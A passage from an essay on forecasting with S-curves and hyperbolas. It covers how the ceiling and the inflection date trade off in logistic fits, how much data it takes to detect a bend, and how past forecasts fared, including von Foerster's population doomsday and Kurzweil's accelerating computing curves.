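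If the ceilings rise tenfold every 10 years and r is 50% a year, the growth rate averages 23% a year but swings between about 18% and 28% in every decade. Growth is superexponential for about five years at a time, during which the quantity triples. A forecaster with only those five years of data would see a steadily rising growth rate, even though the long-run rate is constant.

To produce a hyperbola, the intervals must shrink by a constant factor, as its doubling times do. If the first interval is D, each later one is a fraction f of the one before, and the ceilings still rise c-fold, the dates converge on ts = D/(1 − f). The total then follows a hyperbola, A/(ts − t)^q, with q = (ln c)/ln(1/f). If tenfold stages take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, the singularity comes at year 20 and q is 3.3. The simple hyperbola, with q = 1, requires each tenfold stage to take a tenth as long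 as the last.

Closer spacing isn't enough by itself. The nth technology adds r·xn(1 − pn) a year, where xn is its level and pn the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. This is at most r·xn, and adding up all the technologies gives

x' ≤ rx

If every technology has the same growth rate r, the total can't grow faster than r, no matter how high the ceilings are or how close together the dates fall. To follow a hyperbola, each new technology must also have a higher r than the last. In the example, r has to double at every stage.

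### Multiplying the curves instead of adding them

Improvements to AI may multiply one another. Better training makes a model more capable, and teaching it to reason step by step then raises that capability by some factor. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani prove a theorem about such products in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They take k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and r = 1, and space their inflection points evenly, at least 2 time units apart. With σ(u) for 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and α for the spacing, the product is

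f(t) = σ(t − α)·σ(t − 2α)· … ·σ(t − kα)

Well below its inflection point, σ(u) is nearly e^u, and well above it σ(u) is nearly 1. At the date jα, the first j curves have reached or passed their inflection points. The next is α short of its own, the one after that 2α short, and so on. Multiplying the small factors gives e raised to −α(1 + 2 + … + (k − j)), or

f ≈ e^(−α(k − j)(k − j + 1)/2)

The rest of the proof shows that the approximations cost only a bounded factor, because the errors shrink geometrically from one curve to the next. The theorem has three parts:

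- Up to t = 0, f lies between a fifth of e^(kt)·e^(−αk(k + 1)/2) and the whole of it. Growth is exponential, at a rate of k.
- Between jα and (j + 1)α, f is at least e^(−α(k − j + 1)(k − j)/2)/20 and at most e^(−α(k − j − 1)(k − j)/2).
- After the last inflection point, at kα, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

Smoothing out the steps in the middle phase gives f ≈ e^(−(α/2)(k − t/α)²). The slope of the exponent is k − t/α, so the relative growth rate falls steadily from k to zero. Ge, Bastani and Bastani describe this phase as continuing exponential progress, which is inaccurate because exponential growth has a constant relative rate. They also say, accurately, that the base of the exponent decays.

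There is a shorter way to see the slowdown. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the growth rates add up:

g = (1 − p1) + (1 − p2) + … + (1 − pk)

Every term in the growth rate g falls over time, so g falls too. With five curves spaced 4 units apart, g is 5.0 at t = 0, 3.0 at t = 10 and 0.5 at the last inflection point. Because g falls whatever the spacing, no product of plain logistic curves is ever superexponential.

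This result depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that all k curves start near zero and grow at their full exponential rate from the beginning, even those whose inflection points are far in the future. But an invention that nobody has made yet multiplies present ability by 1, not by a tiny number that is already growing exponentially. The model that the same paper fits to AI time horizons allows for this, because its reasoning factor is 1 + m·σ, a logistic curve that rises from a floor of 1.

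If every factor has that form, each one eventually multiplies the total by 1 + m, so evenly spaced factors give steady growth of ln(1 + m)/D on average, where D is the interval between them. With m = 9 and an interval of 10 years, that is 23% a year, the same as for the sum of tenfold stages. Growth speeds up as the first factors arrive, stays roughly constant through the middle and slows after the last. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect each further breakthrough to bring slower growth than the one before. In both versions, growth still levels off after the final breakthrough, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani say that whether another breakthrough is coming is a question for people who know the field.

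### Kurzweil's ever steeper curves

Kurzweil expects breakthroughs to keep coming, and to come faster. He argues that each approach to a technology follows an S-curve, and that moving from one approach to the next joins these curves into continuing exponential growth. Integrated circuits were the fifth approach to computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) summarise Kurzweil's later version as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, that produces constant exponential growth.

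The average growth rate over a stage is the logarithm of the gain divided by the length of the stage. If the stages get shorter and the gain stays the same, growth accelerates. The curves can get steeper while the growth rate stays constant only if the logarithm of the gain shrinks in the same proportion as the length of the stage.

Kurzweil argued in a 2001 essay that computing power per dollar had grown faster than exponentially, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He attributed this to feedback between computing and knowledge. In his model, knowledge, W, grows in proportion to the computing in use, which depends on both knowledge and a budget that grows exponentially. This gives W' = ke^(nt)·W, where k and n are constants, so the relative growth rate, ke^(nt), rises exponentially.

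This is double-exponential growth, which accelerates forever and is finite at every date. In the formula that Kurzweil fits to twentieth-century machines, calculations per second for $1,000 equal

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and never reaches zero. The acceleration is obvious over a century but hard to see over the ten years around 2000, when the formula departs from a straight line on a log plot by only about 9% while computing per dollar rises some 300-fold.

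The essay also says that the time between shifts in approach halves every decade. That rule doesn't lead to a singularity either, because only a finite number of shifts happen by any given date. Hyperbolic growth requires the interval to shrink by a fixed fraction at every shift, however little time the shift takes.

Korotayev (2018) argues in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that a list of milestones Kurzweil used in a later book does follow the hyperbolic rule. The list runs from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and the number of milestones per year fits

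2.054/(2029 − t)

This comes to about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around AD 29. Adding up the rate until it reaches one milestone shows that each interval should be about 0.61 times as long as the one before. In an independent list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, the intervals shrink by a factor of 2.67. Korotayev's 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, give that list's singularity date as 2004.

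The fit to Kurzweil's list has an R² of 0.999, but much of that agreement comes from how the two variables are calculated. The rate at each milestone is one divided by the interval to the next, and the time left is the sum of that interval and all the later ones. Because the intervals range from billions of years to decades, the two variables are bound to be strongly correlated. The choice of milestones also matters, since people remember recent events in finer detail than ancient ones. Even a perfect fit would show only how often milestones occur, not how much each one adds.

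Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029 either. He reads the date as an inflection point after which development slows, much as a hyperbola with a ceiling would. Earlier S-curves don't guarantee that a new one will arrive in time. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, whom Ekers cites, thought that a field reaching its ceiling might find a new technology, but might also become chaotic or die out. Ekers draws the rather simplified conclusion that the fields still active today are those that kept up exponential growth. If so, long and smooth successions of S-curves are common among surviving fields partly because fields without them are no longer active.

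## What does the choice of inflection point change, and when do the data settle it?

The choice of inflection point determines the ceiling of a logistic forecast but barely affects the fit to early data. Delaying the inflection point by one doubling time doubles the ceiling. When measurements are noisy, a forecaster usually can't tell which date is right until the inflection point has arrived or passed.

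### The trade-off between ceiling and date

Far below the ceiling, e^(−r(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula hardly matters:

x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) ≈ K·e^(−r·t0)·e^(rt)

This is an exponential with the constant K·e^(−r·t0) in front. Early data can determine r and that constant, but not K and t0 separately, because any pair that gives the same constant fits equally well. If K doubles, e^(−r·t0) must halve, so t0 must move later by ln 2/r, which is one doubling time.

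Take a quantity that is now at about 1 and doubles every 4 months. Raising its ceiling 1,024-fold takes ten doublings, so the inflection point moves 40 months later. To see how little this changes the past, write E for the early exponential, K·e^(−r·t0)·e^(rt). Then K/E is e^(−r(t − t0)), and the logistic formula becomes x = K/(1 + K/E), or

1/x = 1/E + 1/K

The table uses this formula for ceilings of 100 and 102,400.

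| Month | Early exponential | Ceiling 100, inflection in month 27 | Ceiling 102,400, inflection in month 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| −12 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.00 | 7.41 | 8.00 |
| 24 | 64.0 | 39.0 | 64.0 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 91 | 1,014 |
| 60 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 24,800 |

The two logistic curves differ by 1% today and by less at every earlier date. In 40 months they will differ elevenfold.

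The same formula gives the precision needed to find the ceiling. Holding E fixed and differentiating gives dx/x² = dK/K², and therefore

dx/x = p·dK/K

When a quantity has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, a 1% change in the ceiling changes its current level by only p times 1%. That is 0.1% at a tenth of the ceiling and 0.01% at a hundredth. To estimate the ceiling to within 10% when the quantity is at a tenth of it, a forecaster would have to know how far the level is below the early exponential to within 1% of the level.

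In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2023) fitted a logistic curve to 22 simulated measurements of a tumour's radius over its first five days, when it was still far below its final size. The data gave a lower bound on the final radius, since it couldn't be smaller than the tumour already was, but no upper bound.

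### The cost of extending the exponential

Multiplying 1/x = 1/E + 1/K by x gives 1 = x/E + p. The ratio of the extended exponential to the logistic curve is therefore

E/x = 1/(1 − p)

| Fraction of the ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic | Relative growth rate, as a share of r | Time from the inflection point, if the early doubling time is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 99% | 27 months before |
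| 10% | 1.11 | 90% | 13 months before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 75% | 6 months before |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 13 months after |

When the logistic curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% too high, a gap most measurements of technology could not detect. At the inflection point, the exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve. Once the logistic curve is nearly flat, the overestimate doubles about every 4 months.

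A forecaster who keeps refitting the exponential to recent data will do better than this in the short run, because the fitted growth rate will fall with the real one, but the refitted curve will still have no ceiling.

### One curve, three appearances

A short stretch of a logistic curve can look exponential, linear or saturated, depending on where the inflection point falls. Suppose again that the early doubling time is 4 months and the data cover one year.

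If the quantity ends the year at a tenth of its ceiling, it grows about sevenfold during the year. An exponential drawn through the first and last points is within about 2% of the logistic curve at midyear, so the data look exponential.

If the inflection point falls in the middle of the year, the level rises from 26% to 74% of the ceiling during that year. A straight line between the end points is never off by more than 0.8% of the ceiling, so a forecaster could reasonably conclude that growth is linear.

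If the year starts at 90% of the ceiling, the quantity ends at 98.6%. The remaining gap, K − x, shrinks almost exponentially, halving about every 4 months. Data from this stretch determine the ceiling very well, but they provide little information about r once the gap is smaller than the measurement errors.

### Why a log plot has no inflection point

On a plain plot, a logistic curve switches from bending upward to bending downward at t0. On a log plot, it bends downward throughout, most strongly at t0, where the slope has fallen to half its initial value.

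A forecaster looking at a straight-looking log plot should therefore watch for a falling slope as the sign of slowing, rather than wait for an inflection point. The slope falls very late relative to the total growth, and by the inflection point a plain logistic curve has only one doubling left.

### Curves that turn at other heights

A logistic curve has its inflection point at half the ceiling, so if absolute growth has just peaked, a logistic model predicts that the quantity will double once more. Other S-curves give different forecasts.

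The Gompertz curve, which Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe human ages, is

x = K·e^(−e^(−b(t − t0)))

Taking logarithms gives ln x = ln K − e^(−b(t − t0)), and differentiating gives the relative growth rate, g = b·e^(−b(t − t0)), which decays exponentially (g' = −bg). Since x'' = (g' + g²)x, the inflection point comes when g = b. Then e^(−b(t − t0)) is 1, so x is K/e, or 37% of the ceiling, with 2.7-fold growth still to come.

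On a Richards curve, x' = rx(1 − (x/K)^β), the height of the inflection point is adjustable. Setting the derivative of the right-hand side to zero gives (x/K)^β = 1/(1 + β), so

x = K/(1 + β)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the inflection point is at half the ceiling, as in the logistic curve. It falls towards 37% of the ceiling, the Gompertz value, as β approaches zero, and is at 70% when β = 5.

The choice matters well before the inflection point. Suppose a quantity is at level 1 and growing at 10% a year, and its growth rate is falling by half a percentage point a year. All three curves can match those facts exactly.

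| Curve | Ceiling | Years until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| Richards, β = 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Logistic | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Gompertz | 7.4 | 13.9 |

Even perfect knowledge of the level, the growth rate and the bend thus leaves the ceiling uncertain by a factor of more than four.

Data can sometimes reject one of the shapes without settling the ceiling. Molina-Cuevas (2020), in *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak*, fitted these curves to confirmed cases up to 28 April 2020. For the United States, the Gompertz curve gave a ceiling of 1.35 million cases and a logistic curve with an added constant gave 1.04 million. Both appeared to fit very well, with adjusted R² values of 0.9998 and 0.9977. Akaike's information criterion, which compares likelihoods and penalises extra parameters, overwhelmingly favoured the Gompertz curve. That curve described the first wave better,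 but its ceiling was still far too low, because the United States went on to record tens of millions of cases.

Letting the shape vary can also make the estimated dates less accurate. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (2026) tested this with simulated records of seasonal plant growth, sampled every 12 days. When the true curve was asymmetric, an ordinary logistic fit put the date of 10% growth about 15 days off on average. A free shape cut this average error to 5 days, but the estimates varied so much that the root-mean-square error rose from 16 days to 22. When the true curve was an ordinary logistic, the free shape doubled the root-mean-square error for the 10% date, from 3.1 days to 6.4, and hardly affected the 50% date.

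### Slowing that is invisible in early data

So far the slowing has been present from the start, though small. *Sigmoids behaving badly* argues that it may be completely absent from early data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* writes S-shaped growth as

x' = k·H(x)·x

where H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. For a logistic curve H is 1 − x/K, so it falls from the beginning. That is an assumption about the mechanism, and the paper offers a simple alternative:

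H = 1 up to half the ceiling, and 2 − 2x/K above it

Growth is now exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, which is the inflection point. Curves with ceilings of 0.5 and 5 are therefore identical until the quantity reaches 0.25, and even unlimited error-free measurements before then could not tell them apart. The second curve reaches its inflection point at a quantity ten times larger, which is 13 months later if the doubling time is 4 months.

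Some real mechanisms behave like a function with a sudden corner. In the model that Browning and Simpson used to generate their tumour data, every cell gets enough nutrients until the radius reaches 120 micrometres, so growth is exactly exponential up to that size. Their five days of early data ended at about 53 micrometres, well within this exponential phase. A new technology may behave similarly if its first buyers are enthusiasts, because their purchases are weak evidence of how many ordinary people will want it.

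*Sigmoids behaving badly* also simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity. The two epidemics had different incubation periods and levels of immunity, but their case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely. A forecaster on day 18 would have had no statistical grounds for preferring either outcome.

This argument is stronger than the one about noise, because more precise data will eventually separate two logistic curves but can't reveal a slowing that hasn't begun. It matters more when the limiting factor is a shortage that begins at some threshold, since early data then contain no trace of it. If the factor instead acts in proportion to the level, as in the logistic rule, early data contain a faint trace.

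### What fitting trials found

Even when the true curve is known to be logistic, fits to its early part are unreliable. *Sigmoids behaving badly* took a curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and an inflection point at time 0, and sampled it at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, with random errors of 0.05. At the first three times, the curve is below 0.05, so the typical error was larger than the value being measured. The paper estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, initially treating every value between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

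The paper concludes that knowing the growth rate gives better estimates, but its results give little support for this. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14 with the growth rate unknown and 0.19 with it known. If those figures describe the scatter across the 500 trials, combining them with the average errors gives nearly equal typical errors of 0.18 and 0.19. The test also makes the method look better than it is, because the starting assumption had an average of exactly 1, the true ceiling, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have got the right answer.

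John D. Cook's trial in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* used the same curve and the same size of error, with 16 random points. The algorithm failed when the data stopped at or before the inflection point. When the data ran up to 88% of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. That range is surprisingly wide so late in the climb, but it includes the most extreme of about a thousand runs, and a typical estimate would have been much closer to the true ceiling.

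A reader of Cook's post then fitted 10,000 points between −5 and −2 with a Bayesian method. The fit estimated the growth rate well, with a 90% interval of 0.91 to 1.01. It still estimated the ceiling and the inflection date poorly, because a change in one could offset a change in the other, as expected from the formula K·e^(−r·t0).

The most systematic trial, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gave more encouraging results. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that data covering at least half of the curve, with errors below 10% on each point, give the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, quotes the same rule with 95% confidence. The estimate of the ceiling becomes much more precise when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy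 Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the cumulative US output of crude oil extracted by traditional methods. With 85% of the curve covered, it gives the ceiling to within 2.8% and the midpoint, in June 1976, to within three months.

All these margins assume that the process is logistic. The rule of thumb has a further weakness, because Modis states it for data that cover half of the fitted curve, and a forecaster doesn't know how much of the true curve the data cover. If the fit puts the ceiling much too low, the data will seem to cover half of the curve when they cover only a small part of it.

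### Why fitted inflection points fall near the present

Modis, who had made at least 15,000 logistic fits, warns that fitting programs are generally biased towards a low ceiling and that larger errors in the data make the bias worse. *Sigmoids behaving badly* found the same tendency in a simulated outbreak. Until the outbreak's turning point, around day 20, successive logistic fits placed the inflection point close to the day of the forecast. According to the paper, early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. These are the same error, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point.

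The formula 1/x = 1/E + 1/K suggests one reason for the bias. The data measure 1/K, which is close to zero for early data. Suppose the level is 1, the true ceiling is 100 and the error in 1/K is about 0.1. Estimates of 1/K will then mostly lie between −0.09 and 0.11. A negative estimate implies no ceiling, so the forecaster will probably discard it as a failed fit or report an exponential. Most of the positive estimates imply ceilings between 9 and 100. The logistic forecasts that remain are therefore mostly too low, even if the errors in the data are symmetrical.

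Methods that don't assume a particular curve can have a similar problem. *Developing methods for identifying the inflection point of a convex/concave curve* (Christopoulos, 2014) proposes locating the inflection point from the areas between the data and straight lines drawn across them. If the data only bend upward, and so contain no inflection point, the method can return a point near the edge of the data, which in a current series is the present day.

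An estimated inflection point near the date of the forecast is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-shaped curve to AI time horizons, with one inflection point shortly before the forecast date and another shortly after it. A biased fit would also tend to put them there.

Modis corrects the estimated ceiling by repeating the fit with different weights on the data, usually with more weight on recent points, and keeping the highest result. *Sigmoids behaving badly* suggests treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. Both corrections are sensible when growth slows late, but they could make the forecast too high if growth slows strongly from the start, as on a Gompertz curve.

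### How much data it takes to see the bend

A forecaster can leave the ceiling for later and start with a simpler question, whether the log plot bends and in which direction. Whether the data can settle this depends on the number of measurements, their errors and, above all, the length of time they cover.

Suppose that n evenly spaced measurements of ln x cover a window of length w, each with an independent random error of typical size s. Let τ be the time from the middle of the window, and fit the parabola

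ln x = a + bτ + cτ²/2

The coefficient c is the bend, (ln x)''. To find its standard error, separate the part of τ² that the other two terms can't imitate. The average of τ² over the window is w²/12, and the constant a can absorb that. The line bτ can absorb none of the rest, because τ² is symmetrical about the middle. What remains is

z = τ² − w²/12

Least squares then estimates c/2 with a variance of s² divided by the sum of z² over all the points. The average of τ⁴ over the window is w⁴/80, so the average of z² is

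w⁴/80 − (w²/12)² = w⁴/80 − w⁴/144 = w⁴/180

The sum over n points is about nw⁴/180. The standard error of c/2 is therefore √180·s/(√n·w²), and that of c is twice as large:

standard error of the bend ≈ 26.8·s/(√n·w²)

Engineers and physicists have long used this result. *Data Smoothing and Trend Estimation* (Turner, 1967) derives it for estimating the acceleration of aircraft, and *An extension of the Gluckstern formulas for multiple scattering* (Drasal and Riegler, 2018) gives it for the curved tracks of particles through evenly spaced detectors. The exact version for small n gives slightly smaller errors.

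If s = 0.3, a typical measurement is off by about a third. With 15 such measurements over 2 years, the standard error is 26.8 × 0.3/(3.87 × 4), or 0.52 per year squared. The exact formula gives 0.46.

The bends that a forecaster might hope to detect are too small to stand out from this uncertainty. A doubling time of 4 months means a relative growth rate of 2.08 a year. On a hyperbola whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last, the bend at that growth rate is 2.08²/6.58, or +0.66 per year squared. On a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling, it is −2.08²/9, or −0.48. Both are less than 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the same two years of data could easily come from an exponential, a hyperbola heading for a singularity in about three years, or a logistic curve that is about to level off.

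With 25 measurements over 3 years, the standard error falls to 0.18. The hyperbola's bend is then 3.7 standard errors from zero and the logistic curve's is 2.7, so either would probably be detectable. Most of the improvement comes from the longer window, because adding ten measurements to the original two years would have reduced the standard error only to 0.40.

These comparisons are too optimistic about the logistic curve because they use the bend in the middle of the window. A curve that is at a tenth of its ceiling in the middle of a three-year window will be at 78% by the end. Forecasters make their predictions at the end of the window, so they need to know how far the curve has climbed by then. The next table gives the average bend from fitting a parabola to the last three years of a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 4 months.

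| Fraction of the ceiling at the end of the window | Fitted bend, per year squared | Number of standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.04 | 0.2 |
| 25% | −0.11 | 0.6 |
| 50% | −0.26 | 1.5 |
| 75% | −0.51 | 2.8 |
| 90% | −0.75 | 4.2 |

When each measurement is off by 30%, the bend passes two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, somewhere between 50% and 75% of the ceiling. That is up to six months after the inflection point, so the data settle the question only when absolute growth has already peaked. If each measurement were off by 3%, the same bend would be detectable at 10% of the ceiling, about a year before the inflection point.

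The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but often they aren't. For example, several AI models may share a developer or a training method, or be scored on the same flawed test. Drasal and Riegler show, in the simpler case of a particle moving in a straight line, that adding detectors does not improve the estimate of its direction if each detector knocks it slightly off course. The error from each deflection carries over to all later measurements.

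### Turning points in real outbreaks

Epidemiologists making this judgement in real time have also usually recognised turning points after the event. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted Richards curves to the SARS outbreak in Toronto. Three turning points became detectable 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. A fit to data up to 25 May 2003, about a day after the last turning point, predicted 223 cases in total (interval 200 to 247). By early June the estimate had settled at 249, just outside that interval.

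A downward bend may not be a sign of a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled Covid-19 in Spain with a rule under which lockdown reduces the growth rate to a new constant. Cases peak and fall if the new rate is negative, but keep growing exponentially at a slower pace if it is positive. The log plot bends downward in both cases. The model fitted the data up to 29 March 2020 well and gave a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the low probability wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the government could not tell from the bend which course the country was on.

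### Getting the ceiling from somewhere else

Because K and t0 trade off, a forecaster who knows the ceiling K from other evidence can date the inflection point t0 from early data alone. It is the time when the early exponential E, extended forward, reaches K. For example, a quantity that is now at 1, far below its ceiling, and doubles every 4 months will reach its inflection point in about 40 months if the ceiling is 1,000. If the true ceiling is 2,000, that date is wrong by only 4 months.

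This works best when something physical sets the limit. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and a market share can't exceed 100%. A known date for the turning point can also help estimate the ceiling. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreak converged only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. When the researchers fixed it in advance at the start of February, March or April 2016, the estimates converged as data came in. The closer the assumed date was to the true one, the closer the estimates came to the one made with the full data.

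## How have past forecasts from such curves turned out?

Some forecasters have extended an accelerating curve too far, and others have set a ceiling too low. World population stopped following its accelerating curve in the late twentieth century. The US population and the use of solar power both grew far past the levels at which forecasters expected them to flatten.

### The population hyperbola

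Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted their 1960 hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. With t as the calendar year, the result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The root-mean-square deviation from the curve was about 7%. The singularity date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November 2026, and the paper gave the date of doomsday as Friday the 13th. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The day has passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion.

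The forecast for 2020 is 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − 2020)^0.99, or 26.6 billion people. The actual population was 7.9 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

For three decades the forecast was, if anything, too low. Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday.

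The growth rate had peaked much earlier. The formula implies a relative growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), or 1.5% a year in 1963. The actual rate that year was 2.1%, according to World Bank figures in FRED's *Population Growth for World*, and it stayed between 2.04% and 2.12% until 1970. Sources disagree about the exact year of the peak, but this hardly matters because the rate changed so little over that period. The rate then fell below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, while the rate implied by the formula kept rising. The two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. By then the population was so far above the curve that the curve took about twenty years to catch up.

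A forecaster who checked only the level would therefore have thought the hyperbola still held for two decades after growth had fallen below the rate it predicted. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, makes the opposite mistake by calling 1960 the last year in which the equation held.

Alexander's explanation of the failure is more convincing. The hyperbola depends on feedback between population and technology. In the twentieth century, better medicine, sanitation and food supply cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, which pushed growth to its peak. Then couples began to have fewer children than they could afford to raise, so the feedback broke down because more wealth no longer meant more people.

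Biology would have stopped the hyperbolic growth soon afterwards anyway. Even the fastest-growing countries have rarely sustained a natural increase of 4% a year, and the formula requires more than that from early 2002 (2026.87 − 0.99/0.04). *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that by the end of 2025 the formula had the population doubling every six months. Von Foerster surely knew that such growth was impossible. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) reads his paper as tongue-in-cheek, and the paper's closing pages propose a "peoplo-stat" that would hold births down to the level of deaths.

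Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. A singularity date that keeps moving later is a warning sign, but this one was apparently settling down, and the forecast still failed. Its margin of five and a half years allowed for errors in the fitted numbers but not for a change in the rule of growth.

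Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the hyperbola to data from 1700 to 2000 and got a singularity date of 2030. To describe the slowdown since then, Yakovenko replaced the infinity with a peak:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²), with C = 263 billion person-years

This curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. It is probably already wrong. Yakovenko's own figure for mid-2023 is 8.062 billion, and the world adds about 69 million people a year, according to Our World in Data. At that pace, the population passed the curve's peak around the end of 2025. The UN (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

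### Was the long record ever hyperbolic?

Growth clearly sped up in recent centuries, but researchers dispute whether it followed a hyperbola for thousands of years before that. The answer affects how much weight a forecast should give to an old acceleration.

The most careful case for a long acceleration is Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). It models gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model is the hyperbolic rule g = s·y^B, where y is world product and B is the exponent called ε above, plus small corrections and random shocks. A shock such as a plague or a lucky invention changes the level of output and therefore all later growth.

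The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The model predicts a singularity, with a median date of 2047. Using yearly data after 1950, instead of data at ten-year intervals, lowers B to 0.43. Fitting the same model to population alone moves the median date to 2175.

The 2047 date is hard to reconcile with recent growth. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is 1/(ε(ts − t)), so an economy whose output would become infinite in 2047 should have been growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, in 2019. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year.

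*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) found the same weakness with a hold-out test, which fits a model to earlier data only and scores it on later data. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated thousands of paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of them. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and all four since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, such surprises would be scattered at random. Their clustering suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than a random deviation from a smooth curve.

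In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) finds very little support for the claim that growth has long been hyperbolic. The early data are mostly guesswork. The economist Michael Kremer's influential 1993 paper used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. A single transition from slow to fast growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. When Garfinkel regressed population growth on population up to 1700, the exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which corresponds to plain exponential growth.

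In a rough calculation that assumes 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 450 million in AD 1500, whether population growth sped up after AD 1 depends on which estimate is used for that year. Published estimates run from about 170 to 300 million.

- With 170 million, the population grew 2.6-fold from AD 1 to 1500. At the same rate it would have grown more than 600-fold over the preceding 10,000 years. It actually grew about 40-fold, so growth sped up.
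- With 300 million, it grew 1.5-fold from AD 1 to 1500, which implies only 15-fold growth over the preceding 10,000 years. It actually grew 75-fold, so growth slowed down.

The direction of the bend thus depends on which estimate for AD 1 is right.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any positive B produces a singularity. Roodman also objected that nobody can say which account fits better without an explicit model of the random errors, and Garfinkel's account lacks one. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but added that this would not rule out another, larger episode. A commenter on Garfinkel's post argued that a series of separate exponentials needs more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and still fits the data after 1500 poorly. Garfinkel answered that even those data are partly guesswork, and that potatoes and maize from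 the Americas gave population a one-time boost.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the historical record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That seems fair for the last few centuries but seems to overstate the fit for the millennia before them.

### What the reciprocal plot can and can't settle

Nielsen is much more confident, and claims that population and economic growth were hyperbolic for two million years, until about 1950. The evidence is reciprocal plots, on which Nielsen sees straight lines. In an earlier paper, *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), Nielsen looked for a takeoff from stagnation to growth and found none.

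Nielsen's line for population, in billions, is

1/N = 8.724 − 0.004267t

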